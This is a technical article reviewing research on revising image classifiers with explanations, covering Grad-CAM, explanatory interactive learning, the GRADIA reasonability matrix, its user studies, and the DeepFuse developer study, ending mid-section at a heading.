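# Revising machine learning models with explanations: what user studies show about accuracy and perceived reasonableness

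## What it means to revise a model with explanations

Revising a machine learning model means inspecting it after training and then changing its training data, its loss function (the quantity that training reduces) or its parameters. People often base these changes on explanations, which describe what the model relied on to reach an output. In 2015 Todd Kulesza and colleagues built an early tool for this, an email sorter whose users could see and adjust the words that drove its decisions. Much of the later research is called explanatory interactive learning. It usually targets spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but have nothing to do with the task.

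### Diseased leaves on agar

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, trained to tell sugar beet leaves infected with a fungus from healthy ones. Small leaf discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel, under a camera that records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. The network reached 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, which was suspiciously high because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

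The team then produced saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing the regions of each image that most influenced the output. For infected leaves, the maps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones, so the network had learned to use a cue that worked in this laboratory but probably nowhere else.

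A plant biologist looked at the predictions and the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. She gave her correction as masks outlining the leaf tissue. The team retrained the network with a penalty for relying on anything outside the mask, and the new maps highlighted the leaf, often the spots themselves. The team had no images without the background cue to check the result, so they painted over the background of the test images with an average colour.

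| Test images | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average of the full training images | 50% | 82% |
| Background replaced by the average of the non-leaf regions | 81% | 87% |

With two classes, guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy on the original images fell by four points because the network stopped using a cue that those images still contained. However, on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, no penalty setting that the team tried made the network ignore the background completely.

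*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) divides revising a model with explanations into four steps: select some inputs, explain the model's outputs on them, obtain a person's corrections, and revise the model. A fifth step, checking the revised model, matters just as much for judging a study. In CAIPI, the original algorithm from *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), these steps repeat until the budget runs out or the model is good enough. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user corrects the explanation. The agar network's predictions were mostly "right for the wrong reasons", and more labels of the same kind would not have helped it.

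A heatmap over one leaf is a local explanation because it covers one input. A global explanation describes what the model relies on across a whole dataset, such as the rule "approve the loan if salary exceeds 50,000 and age exceeds 24". Local explanations are easy to correct, since the user can point to the problem region, but a handful of them can mislead. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that a sample that covers the inputs poorly may lead users to trust a model on inputs where its logic is faulty. Schramowski and colleagues addressed this by clustering the heatmaps of the whole test set, which revealed one strategy for healthy leaves and another for infected ones.

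### How a Grad-CAM heatmap comes about

The leaf heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Most of the image studies here use some form of it. Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid that records where in the image a learned pattern occurs.

Take an invented network with only two feature maps, each two cells by two, and a picture with leaf in the left column and agar in the right. The first map responds mainly to agar and the second mainly to green tissue:

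$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first step is to compute the gradient of the score $y$ for "diseased" with respect to every cell, that is, how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Suppose the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.7\\0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&0\\-0.4&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

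Averaging each grid gives one weight per feature map (a "channel weight"): $\alpha_1=0.5$ and $\alpha_2=-0.2$. Agar counts towards "diseased" and green tissue counts against it. Next comes the weighted sum of the feature maps:

$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&2.0\\0.1&1.3\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM then sets negative values to zero, because the map should show only evidence in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted other objects too. Finally, subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range puts everything between 0 and 1:

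$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0.05&0.65\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap highlights the agar, on the right. Before rescaling, the map is $\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A real network may have hundreds of feature maps, each with a grid of perhaps 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches the result over the full image. Studies of image models often call the highlighted region the model's "attention", which is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer.

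The heatmap is an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with a more direct test, in which they covered patches of an image and recorded how the score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254. This was higher than for the earlier methods they tried, but low enough that a heatmap could easily be wrong about which parts of an image affect the network's score.

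### Three routes from a correction to a changed model

CAIPI revises a model by changing its training data. It makes copies of an image, scrambles the part that the user marked as irrelevant, keeps the label, and adds the copies to the training set. Teso and Kersting tested this on small pictures of clothing with a patch added in one corner. The shade of the patch matched the label in training and was random in the test. Without corrections, the network scored 98% in training and 48% in the test. One scrambled copy per image raised the test score to 82%, and five raised it to 86%. Software simulated the user and made no mistakes, so these are best-case figures.

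A developer can also find the examples missing from the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues had a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses using faces and hairstyles, because 78% of the doctors in its training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

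**Adding a penalty to the loss.** The general form is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\, d(M,M')$$

where $M$ is the model's map, $M'$ is a mask that a person drew, $d$ is a distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance matters. Further training of an existing model with such a loss is explanation-guided fine-tuning.

In the invented example, a mask that covers the leaf has ones in the left column and zeros in the right. The average absolute difference between the mask and the map is $(1+1+0.95+0.65)/4=0.9$. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 98%, its prediction loss is $-\ln 0.98\approx0.02$, and with $\lambda=1$ the total loss is 0.92. A second network has the map $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0.7&0\end{pmatrix}$ and gives the correct label a probability of only 90%. Its prediction loss is 0.11, its map differs from the mask by 0.1 on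 average, and its total loss is 0.21. Training therefore favours the second network, which is less confident but uses the leaf.

Researchers have penalised different things. Schramowski and colleagues penalised reliance on the background, leaving the network free to use any part of the leaf. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, used a distance like the one above and found that absolute differences worked better than squared ones when masks were drawn sloppily. These penalties need a model that gradients can flow through, while scrambled copies work with any model but enlarge the training set. On the clothing pictures, a gradient penalty scored 85%, about the same as scrambled copies.

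Users can edit a model's parameters only if the model is simple enough to read. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that displays a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input feature. The tool lets a doctor redraw the curve relating age to the risk of dying from pneumonia so that it rises gradually between ages 81 and 87. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents the same tool as a way for domain experts and data scientists to bring a model into line with their knowledge and values. Users of Kulesza's email sorter also edited parameters, by changing the weights of individual words.

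Users can also edit rules. In a study in *Editable XAI* (2026), participants built and edited rules while they could see an accuracy indicator. This makes the edits a little harder to interpret, because a participant may have drawn on knowledge of the subject or responded to changes in the indicator. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, which helps to tell the two apart.

### What a study can measure, and on whom

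Studies of model revision report four kinds of outcome: the faults participants found, the revised model's accuracy, the reasonableness of its explanations, and participants' opinion of the tool. Success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalises part of this distinction by treating debugging and auditing as separate decision problems. Debugging is scored by the repaired model's test performance, while the auditor has to name the bias in the training data. Someone could name the agar immediately and still be unable to remove it, which is roughly what happened with the colour photographs of the leaves.

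Some experiments collect people's corrections without using them to revise a model. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 713 online participants. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box marking where a classifier had supposedly found a face, and either confirmed the box or moved it. The researchers measured how accurate these corrections were, how far participants agreed with the model, and, in a separate questionnaire, what they thought of it. Corrections were generally accurate, and the order in which errors appeared made only a small difference. Because the classifier was fictitious, the experiments measured the quality of human feedback but could not test whether that feedback would have improved a model.

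Who the participants are also matters. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) separates data scientists and machine learning engineers from data analysts and from domain experts. Engineers read performance metrics and training logs easily but often lack the background to say which evidence is legitimate. The plant biologist could identify legitimate evidence immediately but could not have written the loss function. Lay users, such as the online participants who moved boxes, can judge tasks that need no training, like finding a face. Researchers have built tools for each group. DeepFuse, presented in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023), was designed for engineers. Results from online volunteers do not necessarily apply to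 engineers, who can change or break a model in more ways.

### Why accuracy and reasonableness can come apart

Attention is reasonable when a person judges that it covers the relevant evidence and leaves out irrelevant objects. The model with reasonable attention was more accurate on the repainted leaf images but less accurate on the original ones. The original test images share the spurious correlation with the training data, so a model that uses the correlation scores higher on them.

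A model's attention can improve a great deal while its accuracy hardly changes. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier that labelled people in photographs as male or female, once with a prediction loss alone and once with human masks as well. Three people then judged the heatmaps for 750 test images and found the attention reasonable in 45.2% of cases without the masks and 81.6% with them. Accuracy rose from 82.13% to 82.93%, a difference of six images. Similarly, in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), the choice of explanation loss made no substantial difference to test accuracy but changed how precisely the heatmaps picked out the regions that experts had marked.

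Revising a model can also make it less accurate. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tried 22 combinations of settings on a similar task, using ready-made outlines of the person in each image in place of user feedback. Twenty of the revised models were less accurate than the unrevised one. The combination whose heatmaps overlapped most with the person raised the overlap score from 0.32 to 0.50 but cut accuracy from 74.6% to 66.1%.

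Training may also change the heatmap while leaving the model's behaviour largely as it was. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested for this with images of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They planted a cue that matched the label, which was a coloured patch, a particular background or a colour cast. Penalties on the heatmap raised the share of it that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the cue no longer matched the label. Training on images of the clothing alone, with the rest masked out, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. It worked best for patches and backgrounds, because a colour cast also covers the clothing and masking cannot remove it. To find out what the models relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues also compared their scores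 on pictures containing only the clothing and pictures containing only the cue, a check that does not depend on a heatmap.

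## How people score whether a model's attention is reasonable

Gao and colleagues needed a definition of "reasonable" that different people would apply in the same way. They proposed the reasonability matrix and GRADIA, a fine-tuning method that uses the matrix, and tested both on the classifier that labelled people in photographs as male or female.

### Two questions and four cells

A rater looks at a photograph with the heatmap laid over it and answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the highlighted area shows enough detail to classify the person, and whether it includes details irrelevant to the classification. Attention counts as reasonable only if the first answer is yes and the second is no. A heatmap that covers a man and his skateboard therefore fails, even though the man is clearly visible.

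The matrix combines this judgement with whether the prediction was correct:

| | Reasonable attention | Unreasonable attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct prediction** | Reasonable accurate: the map covers the person | Unreasonable accurate: the map covers a bicycle, but the label is right |
| **Wrong prediction** | Reasonable inaccurate: the map covers a man's beard, but the label is wrong | Unreasonable inaccurate: the map covers a horse, and the label is wrong |

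Ordinary accuracy is the share of images in the top row. Attention accuracy is the share in the left column, whether or not the prediction is correct, so a model could get every label wrong and still have perfect attention accuracy.

The question about irrelevant details only works if raters know which details are irrelevant. Gao and colleagues point out that context can be legitimate evidence. For example, an athlete's face may be neutral while the medal ceremony in the background shows the emotion. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents an explanation method for models that answer questions about images, includes a similar case. The model answered correctly, but its map covered the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had looked at the players. The matrix would probably class this as unreasonable, although court lines are good evidence. Experts can also disagree about what is reasonable,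 as practitioners did over one curve in a loan model.

### How GRADIA weights the cells

An annotator draws a mask for every image outside the reasonable accurate cell, marking the area that the attention should cover. GRADIA then fine-tunes the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}+\sum_{c}\left[w_c\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{pred}}_c+(1-w_c)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{att}}_c\right]$$

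where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the prediction loss on the original training set and $c$ runs over the other three cells. Each cell has a prediction loss, an attention loss (the distance between map and mask) and its own weight $w_c$ between 0 and 1.

The weights let a developer focus on whatever went wrong. In the unreasonable accurate cell the label is already right, so Gao and colleagues suggest a weight below 0.5 on the prediction loss. The invented agar network had a prediction loss of 0.02 and a map that differed from its mask by 0.9. With a weight of 0.2, the combined loss is $0.2\times0.02+0.8\times0.9\approx0.72$, nearly all of it from the map. If another image's map differs from its mask by only 0.1 but the model gives the correct label a probability of 20%, the prediction loss is 1.61. With a weight of 0.8, the combined loss is about 1.31, nearly all of it from the prediction.

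### Study 1: one classifier, fine-tuned in four ways

Gao and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a public collection of captioned images, half showing men and half showing women. They used 3,500 for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing. After training a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, they had one annotator judge its heatmaps on the validation images. The annotator judged 232 heatmaps unreasonable and drew masks for the 295 images where the attention was unreasonable, the prediction was wrong, or both.

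They then fine-tuned this network in four ways. The baseline used the prediction loss alone. The other three added the attention loss, with masks for the misclassified images, for the images with unreasonable attention, or for all 295 images.

Rating four maps for each of 750 images takes more than eight hours at ten seconds a map, which Gao and colleagues considered too long for crowdsourcing. They instead recruited ten people through flyers and word of mouth at a public university in the United States. None were recruited as engineers. Three answered the two questions, and their majority answer was used. The other seven rated the quality of each map from 1 to 5. Before starting, all ten watched a 15-minute video and took a short quiz. The four maps for each image appeared in random order, and participants spent an average of five days on the work.

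| | Baseline, no masks | 119 masks: wrong predictions | 232 masks: unreasonable attention | 295 masks: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable accurate | 306 | 456 | 497 | 518 |
| Unreasonable accurate | 310 | 163 | 117 | 104 |
| Reasonable inaccurate | 33 | 87 | 99 | 94 |
| Unreasonable inaccurate | 101 | 44 | 37 | 34 |
| Accuracy | 82.13% | 82.53% | 81.87% | 82.93% |
| Attention accuracy | 45.20% | 72.40% | 79.47% | 81.60% |
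| Mean IoU | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Mean quality rating (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.68 | 3.81 | 3.97 |

The full model classified 622 images correctly (518 + 104), against 616 (306 + 310) for the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its attention was reasonable on 612 images (518 + 94), against 339 (306 + 33) for the baseline, a gain of 273. The 119 masks for misclassified images were enough to produce a gain of 204. Conditions with more masks did better, but they also chose the images differently, so the study cannot show how much the matrix itself helped. A condition with 295 masks for randomly chosen images would have separated the effect of the matrix from the effect of having more masks.

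The cells also allow a rough test of whether reasonable attention improves predictions. The baseline model was right on 90% of the images with reasonable attention (306 of 339) and on 75% of the rest (310 of 411). If making an image's attention reasonable raised its chance of a correct prediction from 75% to 90%, the 273 additional reasonable maps would have produced about 40 more correct predictions, but there were only six more.

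Reasonable maps also became more common among wrong predictions, rising from 25% of the baseline's errors (33 of 134) to 73% of the full model's (94 of 128). The heatmaps would therefore have been less useful for spotting the full model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues attribute the rise in wrong predictions with reasonable maps to maps that had shrunk until they showed nothing recognisable. This seems inconsistent with their own questions, because such a map doesn't show enough to classify anyone and should count as unreasonable. A simpler explanation is that the maps moved onto people while the number of errors hardly changed.

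### How far the raters agreed

For each pair of the three raters, Cohen's kappa was between 0.75 and 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each call 60% of the maps reasonable, they will agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ by chance. A kappa of 0.75 then means they agreed on 88% of the maps.

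In Study 2, Gao and colleagues recruited three people to rescore the full model, and the majority again found 612 of the 750 maps reasonable. People who have watched the same training video evidently apply the two questions consistently. A different rater might still be stricter or more lenient. The annotator who drew the masks had accepted 69% of the original network's maps on the validation images, while the three raters accepted 45% of the baseline's maps on the test images. The raters' standards are only one possible reason for the gap, because the network had been trained further in between and the photographs were different.

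The differences in attention between the baseline and the other three models were highly significant. However, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned only one model per condition, so their tests account for variation between images and ratings but not between training runs.

### When overlap and raters disagree

Scoring attention by intersection over union (IoU) takes less work than collecting ratings. Someone draws the area that the attention map should cover, and software divides the overlap between that area and the one the map highlights by the total area they cover. If the two areas are the same size, the baseline's IoU of 0.23 means that 37% of each overlaps the other, and the full model's 0.36 means that 53% does. In Study 1, IoU ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did.

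IoU and attention accuracy conflicted in Study 2, where Gao and colleagues compared GRADIA with the Attention Branch Network, an earlier method that adds a separate branch to a network to produce the heatmap. Fine-tuning the Attention Branch Network with 433 masks raised its IoU from 0.19 to 0.29 but lowered its attention accuracy from 22.9% to 5.9%. This happened because the maps spread out, covering more of the person and more of the surroundings. Raters judged that 739 of the 750 maps showed enough to classify the person, up from 725, but that 706 also included irrelevant objects, up from 576. Such maps get partial credit under IoU, but a rater can reject one for including a single recognisable irrelevant object, such as a tennis racket. With GRADIA, 670 maps showed enough to classify the person and 112 included irrelevant objects.

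A developer who looked only at IoU would have concluded that the masks improved the Attention Branch Network's attention. DeepFuse, the later tool for engineers, had strict, moderate and relaxed versions of its automatic scoring. Practitioners who evaluate written explanations also choose between human and automatic scores. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. Those in industry almost always used automated scores because human annotation took too long. One academic described having people annotate a small subset and comparing their answers with the automated scores, a check that would have exposed the problem with the Attention Branch Network.

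Human raters have biases. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph, and found that the drawing style affected the answers. People were also more likely to accept maps that covered too much of the image than maps that covered too little, and more likely to accept maps whose values were nearly all high or low. GRADIA trains towards masks that contain only zeros and ones, so some of the rise in its ratings may come from crisper maps. However, its maps tended to shrink, which should have lowered their ratings.

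Raters can answer Gao and colleagues' two questions from the picture alone. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision instead rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether they trusted the classification. These questions encourage raters to guess about the model. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision and found that, when an explanation lacked the information they wanted, they often filled the gap with plausible assumptions without noticing. Raters using the matrix do not have to make such guesses, but readers of the final score still have to decide whether a reasonable map means the model is reasonable too.

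### Better predictions from very few images

Masks did improve predictions when training photographs were scarce. In another part of Study 2, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller pretrained network on 1, 5, 10 or 50 photographs per class, each with a mask. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other. GRADIA improved on the same network without masks by 7.7%, 5.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% respectively, averaged over ten random selections of photographs. The Attention Branch Network improved less. The balance between prediction loss and attention loss made little difference as long as the attention loss had some weight.

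With one photograph per class, a network has almost no way to tell a person from the background, and a mask provides that information. The advantage shrank as the number of photographs grew, which fits the tiny gain in Study 1, where the network was trained on 3,500. The comparison kept the number of images equal but not the annotator's time, so it doesn't show whether labelling more images would have worked as well. The experiment also didn't ask people to rate the heatmaps.

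*From Attribution to Action* (2025) also reports better predictions across four image collections when training includes masks. One control used the brightness of each pixel as the mask. Even this beat the same model without any mask, although masks learned for the task did better still. Part of the benefit may therefore come from constraining the heatmap at all, whatever the constraint contains.

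### The case for the measure, and a circularity

Gao and colleagues argue that a person can see immediately when a model makes a prediction for the wrong reasons, but that a program to detect this would be hard to build. They also object to judging attention by deleting the highlighted area and measuring how far accuracy falls, because a large fall shows only that the model uses the area, which could still be the wrong one. They chose Grad-CAM because it computes its attention map from the gradients of the prediction itself. The Attention Branch Network produces its map in a separate branch, which in their view makes the map a less reliable explanation.

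These are good reasons to have people look at heatmaps, but the GRADIA study used the same judgement to train the model and to score it. The annotator judged the validation maps by the two questions, then drew masks showing what reasonable attention would look like. GRADIA trained the model to match those masks, and the raters applied the same two questions to the resulting maps. Because the test images were new, the high score shows that the model learned to produce such maps in general, but this is a weaker finding than the same score would be for a model that had never trained on masks.

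*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes fine-tuning an image model on records of where people looked, and a control model on the same records assigned to the wrong images. The model trained on correctly matched records produced maps that were closer to human gaze than the control's on all five measures. Gao and colleagues had no comparable condition with shuffled masks, so some of their improvement could come from a general preference for compact regions near the centre, where photographers tend to put people.

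### Whether Grad-CAM tracks the model

The matrix is informative about a model only if the heatmap reflects what the model uses, a property called faithfulness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests that a faithful map must pass. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned.

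Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a method that produces sharp outlines, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images very similar to some saliency maps. People who judge maps by eye can easily mistake an outline of the object for an explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results depend on the task and data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the tests, so a method's result on them isn't final.

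Later tests of Grad-CAM have had mixed results. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small white marker to the corner of every car image in the training set. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the marker in 100% of the marked test images. It also fell on the empty corner in 92% of unmarked images. A rater would see nothing of interest there, but the model's output apparently still depended on whether the marker was present. Grad-CAM therefore exposed the kind of fault that Gao and colleagues wanted people to find.

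However, a method that works on one network can fail on another. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the lower part of the image, but Grad-CAM-type maps still gave that part positive scores. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that the Grad-CAM maps of two convolutional networks that classify wafer defects carried essentially no information about where the defects were. One network's maps mostly showed a blob in a lower corner, whatever the input.

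Compact attention maps are particularly suspect because they can leave out evidence that the model uses. Gao and colleagues saw attention become smaller and more concentrated from the baseline to the full model, and treated this mostly as an improvement. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and a little beyond, while a variant, Grad-CAM++, highlighted tight regions around the fingers. When the researchers kept only the highlighted region of each image, the model's confidence fell by an average of 54% with the broad maps and 97% with the tight ones.

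### Changing the map without changing the model

Even a heatmap that is faithful at first may stop being faithful once training targets it. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) tried to cause this by fine-tuning networks with a prediction loss plus a penalty on the squared difference between the heatmap and a mask. This is almost the same method as GRADIA's, but their mask marked an uninformative area, the frame around the edge of the image. On a ResNet50, the architecture used in Study 1, this redirected the Grad-CAM map on 97% of 10,000 test images by their criterion. Accuracy on the 1,000-class task fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

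They then tested which image areas a manipulated network relied on, using a different architecture and a related penalty that lowered the scores of the areas the original map had highlighted most. Disturbing areas of the image in the order given by the original map hurt the manipulated network's performance about as much as the original network's. Disturbing them in the order given by the new map hurt its performance less than a random order did. The manipulated network apparently still relied on the areas highlighted by the original map, even though its own map highlighted others.

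This shows that a penalty like GRADIA's can succeed without changing the evidence a model uses, but not that this happened with GRADIA. The edge of an image contains little information about the image's contents, so using it would not have improved the network's predictions. A mask over a person, however, marks useful evidence, which a network may well start to use.

Comparing several explanation methods is one way to check whether a revised model's attention is reasonable. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) reports that correcting a model through one method improved its accuracy on digit images with a planted cue, but did not correct the maps from all other methods. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* likewise found that a different method could give a contradictory map after revision. Dembinsky and colleagues saw the largest improvements in maps closely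 related to the one used in training, and smaller improvements in maps from methods that cover parts of the image and measure the effect on the output.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness before and after revision by replacing pixels in order of importance and recording how soon the prediction changed. In one condition with a coloured patch, accuracy without the patch rose, the model relied more on the clothing, and the maps moved to the clothing, but faithfulness fell for the explanation methods they tried. They conclude that training had changed the maps more than it had changed the model. Before revision, the maps had been faithful because they showed the patch. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, also reported a loose connection between changes in the maps and changes in the model. Training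 with masks helped models cope with changed data, but larger corrections to the maps did not strongly correspond to larger benefits.

The choice of penalty seems to matter. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that the gradient at a single image is a poor training signal because an imperceptible change to the image can alter it drastically. Their penalty applies to the largest gradient on irrelevant features found across many slightly altered versions of each image, so a small gradient at the original image alone is not enough. It reduced test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. This is consistent with an earlier experiment by Heo and colleagues, who tried to manipulate maps averaged over noisy copies of an image. The network lost about ten points of accuracy (counting a prediction as correct if the right class was among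 its top five) before the maps looked convincingly wrong. GRADIA penalises an ordinary Grad-CAM map, which Heo and colleagues could redirect with little loss of accuracy.

Researchers can also test the model directly, without a heatmap. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) describes such a test for breast scans. Researchers fill in the lesion using the surrounding tissue, record how far the classifier's score drops, and subtract the average drop caused by filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A positive result means that the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue. Researchers could run an equivalent test on the models in Study 1 by painting over the person in each test photograph, then the tennis racket or the motorcycle, and comparing how far the score falls before and after fine-tuning.

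## The two-day study in which 12 developers revised an image classifier

Sun and colleagues, four of whom had also developed GRADIA, had 12 people who build image classifiers each revise a faulty one over two consecutive days. Each participant used DeepFuse to search the classifier's heatmaps, correct the unreasonable ones and compare the revised model with the original. In the GRADIA study, the people who drew masks and rated heatmaps were not recruited as engineers, and none of them revised a model.

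Every participant's revised model was more accurate than the original, by 35 points on average. However, ordinary fine-tuning without the participants' corrections raised accuracy by 31 points, and the study's design makes the remaining four-point difference hard to interpret.

### The participants

Sun and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, and picked 12 of the 43 people who completed a screening survey. Six were academic researchers and six worked in industry, on tasks such as reading printed text, detecting fake faces and finding defects in glass. They call all 12 "experienced" in their abstract, but only eight of the developers described themselves that way. Three said they were intermediate and one was a beginner. Eight had already used local explanations to improve a model.

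The screening survey also asked whether applicants had heard of "wrong" attention and understood why detecting it matters, so the group was probably more open to the idea than developers in general. The first session began with a discussion of how heatmaps can help fix a biased classifier, which meant participants knew what kind of fault to expect.

The two sessions lasted 90 minutes and two hours, but tutorials, surveys and an interview took up much of that time. Participants used DeepFuse on the main task for an average of 25 minutes on the first day and 20 minutes on the second. Their total time on the task ranged from 17 to 68 minutes.

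### A star that changed sides

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50 in the GRADIA study, and it had the same task of labelling people in photographs as male or female. Sun and colleagues took 2,000 photographs of single people from Microsoft COCO and planted a fault by adding a green star to the top-left corner of some of them:

| | Men with a star | Women with a star |
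|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training images | 167, a third of the men | None |
| 500 validation images | None | All 250 |
| 500 test images | None | All 250 |

Images with a star were always labeled "male" in the training set and "female" in the other two sets, so a classifier that had learned to predict "male" from the star would get the starred images in those two sets wrong.

The initial model had learned to associate the star with men. It correctly classified 74% of photographs without stars but only 43.8% of the validation images (219 of 500), which is worse than guessing. It mislabelled 194 of the 250 women in the validation set (77.6%), so it must have classified 163 of the 250 men (65%) correctly. The men's images had no star, which probably also made the model more likely to mislabel them, because 60% of the training images without a star showed women.

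If the 74% refers to equal numbers of men and women, and the model did as well on those men as on the men in the validation set, it must have been right on about 83% of women without stars. Adding a star cut that to 22%. Few real datasets contain a shortcut this strong, and almost none contain one that reverses completely between training and testing. The shortcut's strength and reversal made the fault easy to see, but they also left a lot of room for any kind of further training to improve accuracy.

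### From heatmap to mask

DeepFuse lets a developer upload a model and two sets of images, one for diagnosis and one for the final evaluation. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for every validation image, then runs Mask R-CNN, a pretrained network that finds and outlines objects of 80 types, such as people, bicycles and dogs. The developer sees the object types that appear in the highlighted areas, listed from most to least frequent, and marks the relevant ones. For this task the relevant type was "person".

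DeepFuse uses that choice to suggest which heatmaps are reasonable. It puts wrong predictions on the left of the screen and correct ones on the right, and groups the images by object. Developers can reverse a suggestion for one image, a whole group or everything on one side. The 80 object types don't include a green star, so participants had to notice the star themselves.

The next screen shows each unreasonable heatmap beside a suggested correction, the outline that Mask R-CNN drew around the person. The participant can accept the outline or draw a new one. Sun and colleagues built the tool this way because engineers they had interviewed wanted to minimize manual work. Fine-tuning took at least a few hours, so an administrator ran it between the two sessions.

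On the second day, participants examined the results on the test images. They could compare heatmaps side by side, see how IoU was distributed, and view a reasonability matrix. In the GRADIA study, people filled in this matrix by hand. DeepFuse does it automatically, by one of three rules:

- **Strict:** the heatmap covers relevant objects and nothing irrelevant.
- **Moderate:** relevant objects make up the larger part and irrelevant ones the smaller.
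- **Relaxed:** the heatmap overlaps a relevant object at all.

Suppose that 30% of a heatmap falls on a woman and 70% on her tennis racket. The heatmap passes under the relaxed rule and fails under the other two. If the proportions are reversed, it fails only under the strict rule. The choice of rule can therefore change a model's score a great deal, and Sun and colleagues do not state which rule they used to calculate the percentages they report.

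The DeepFuse study's rule for reasonable attention was probably more lenient than the human raters in the GRADIA study. The raters accepted 45% of the heatmaps from a model with a mean IoU of 0.23, while the rule counted attention as reasonable on 79% of images for a model with a mean IoU of 0.26. The studies used different networks and different photographs, but all the photographs showed one person and came from the same collection, and such a small difference in IoU can't easily explain a gap of 34 points.

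### How RES allows for rough masks

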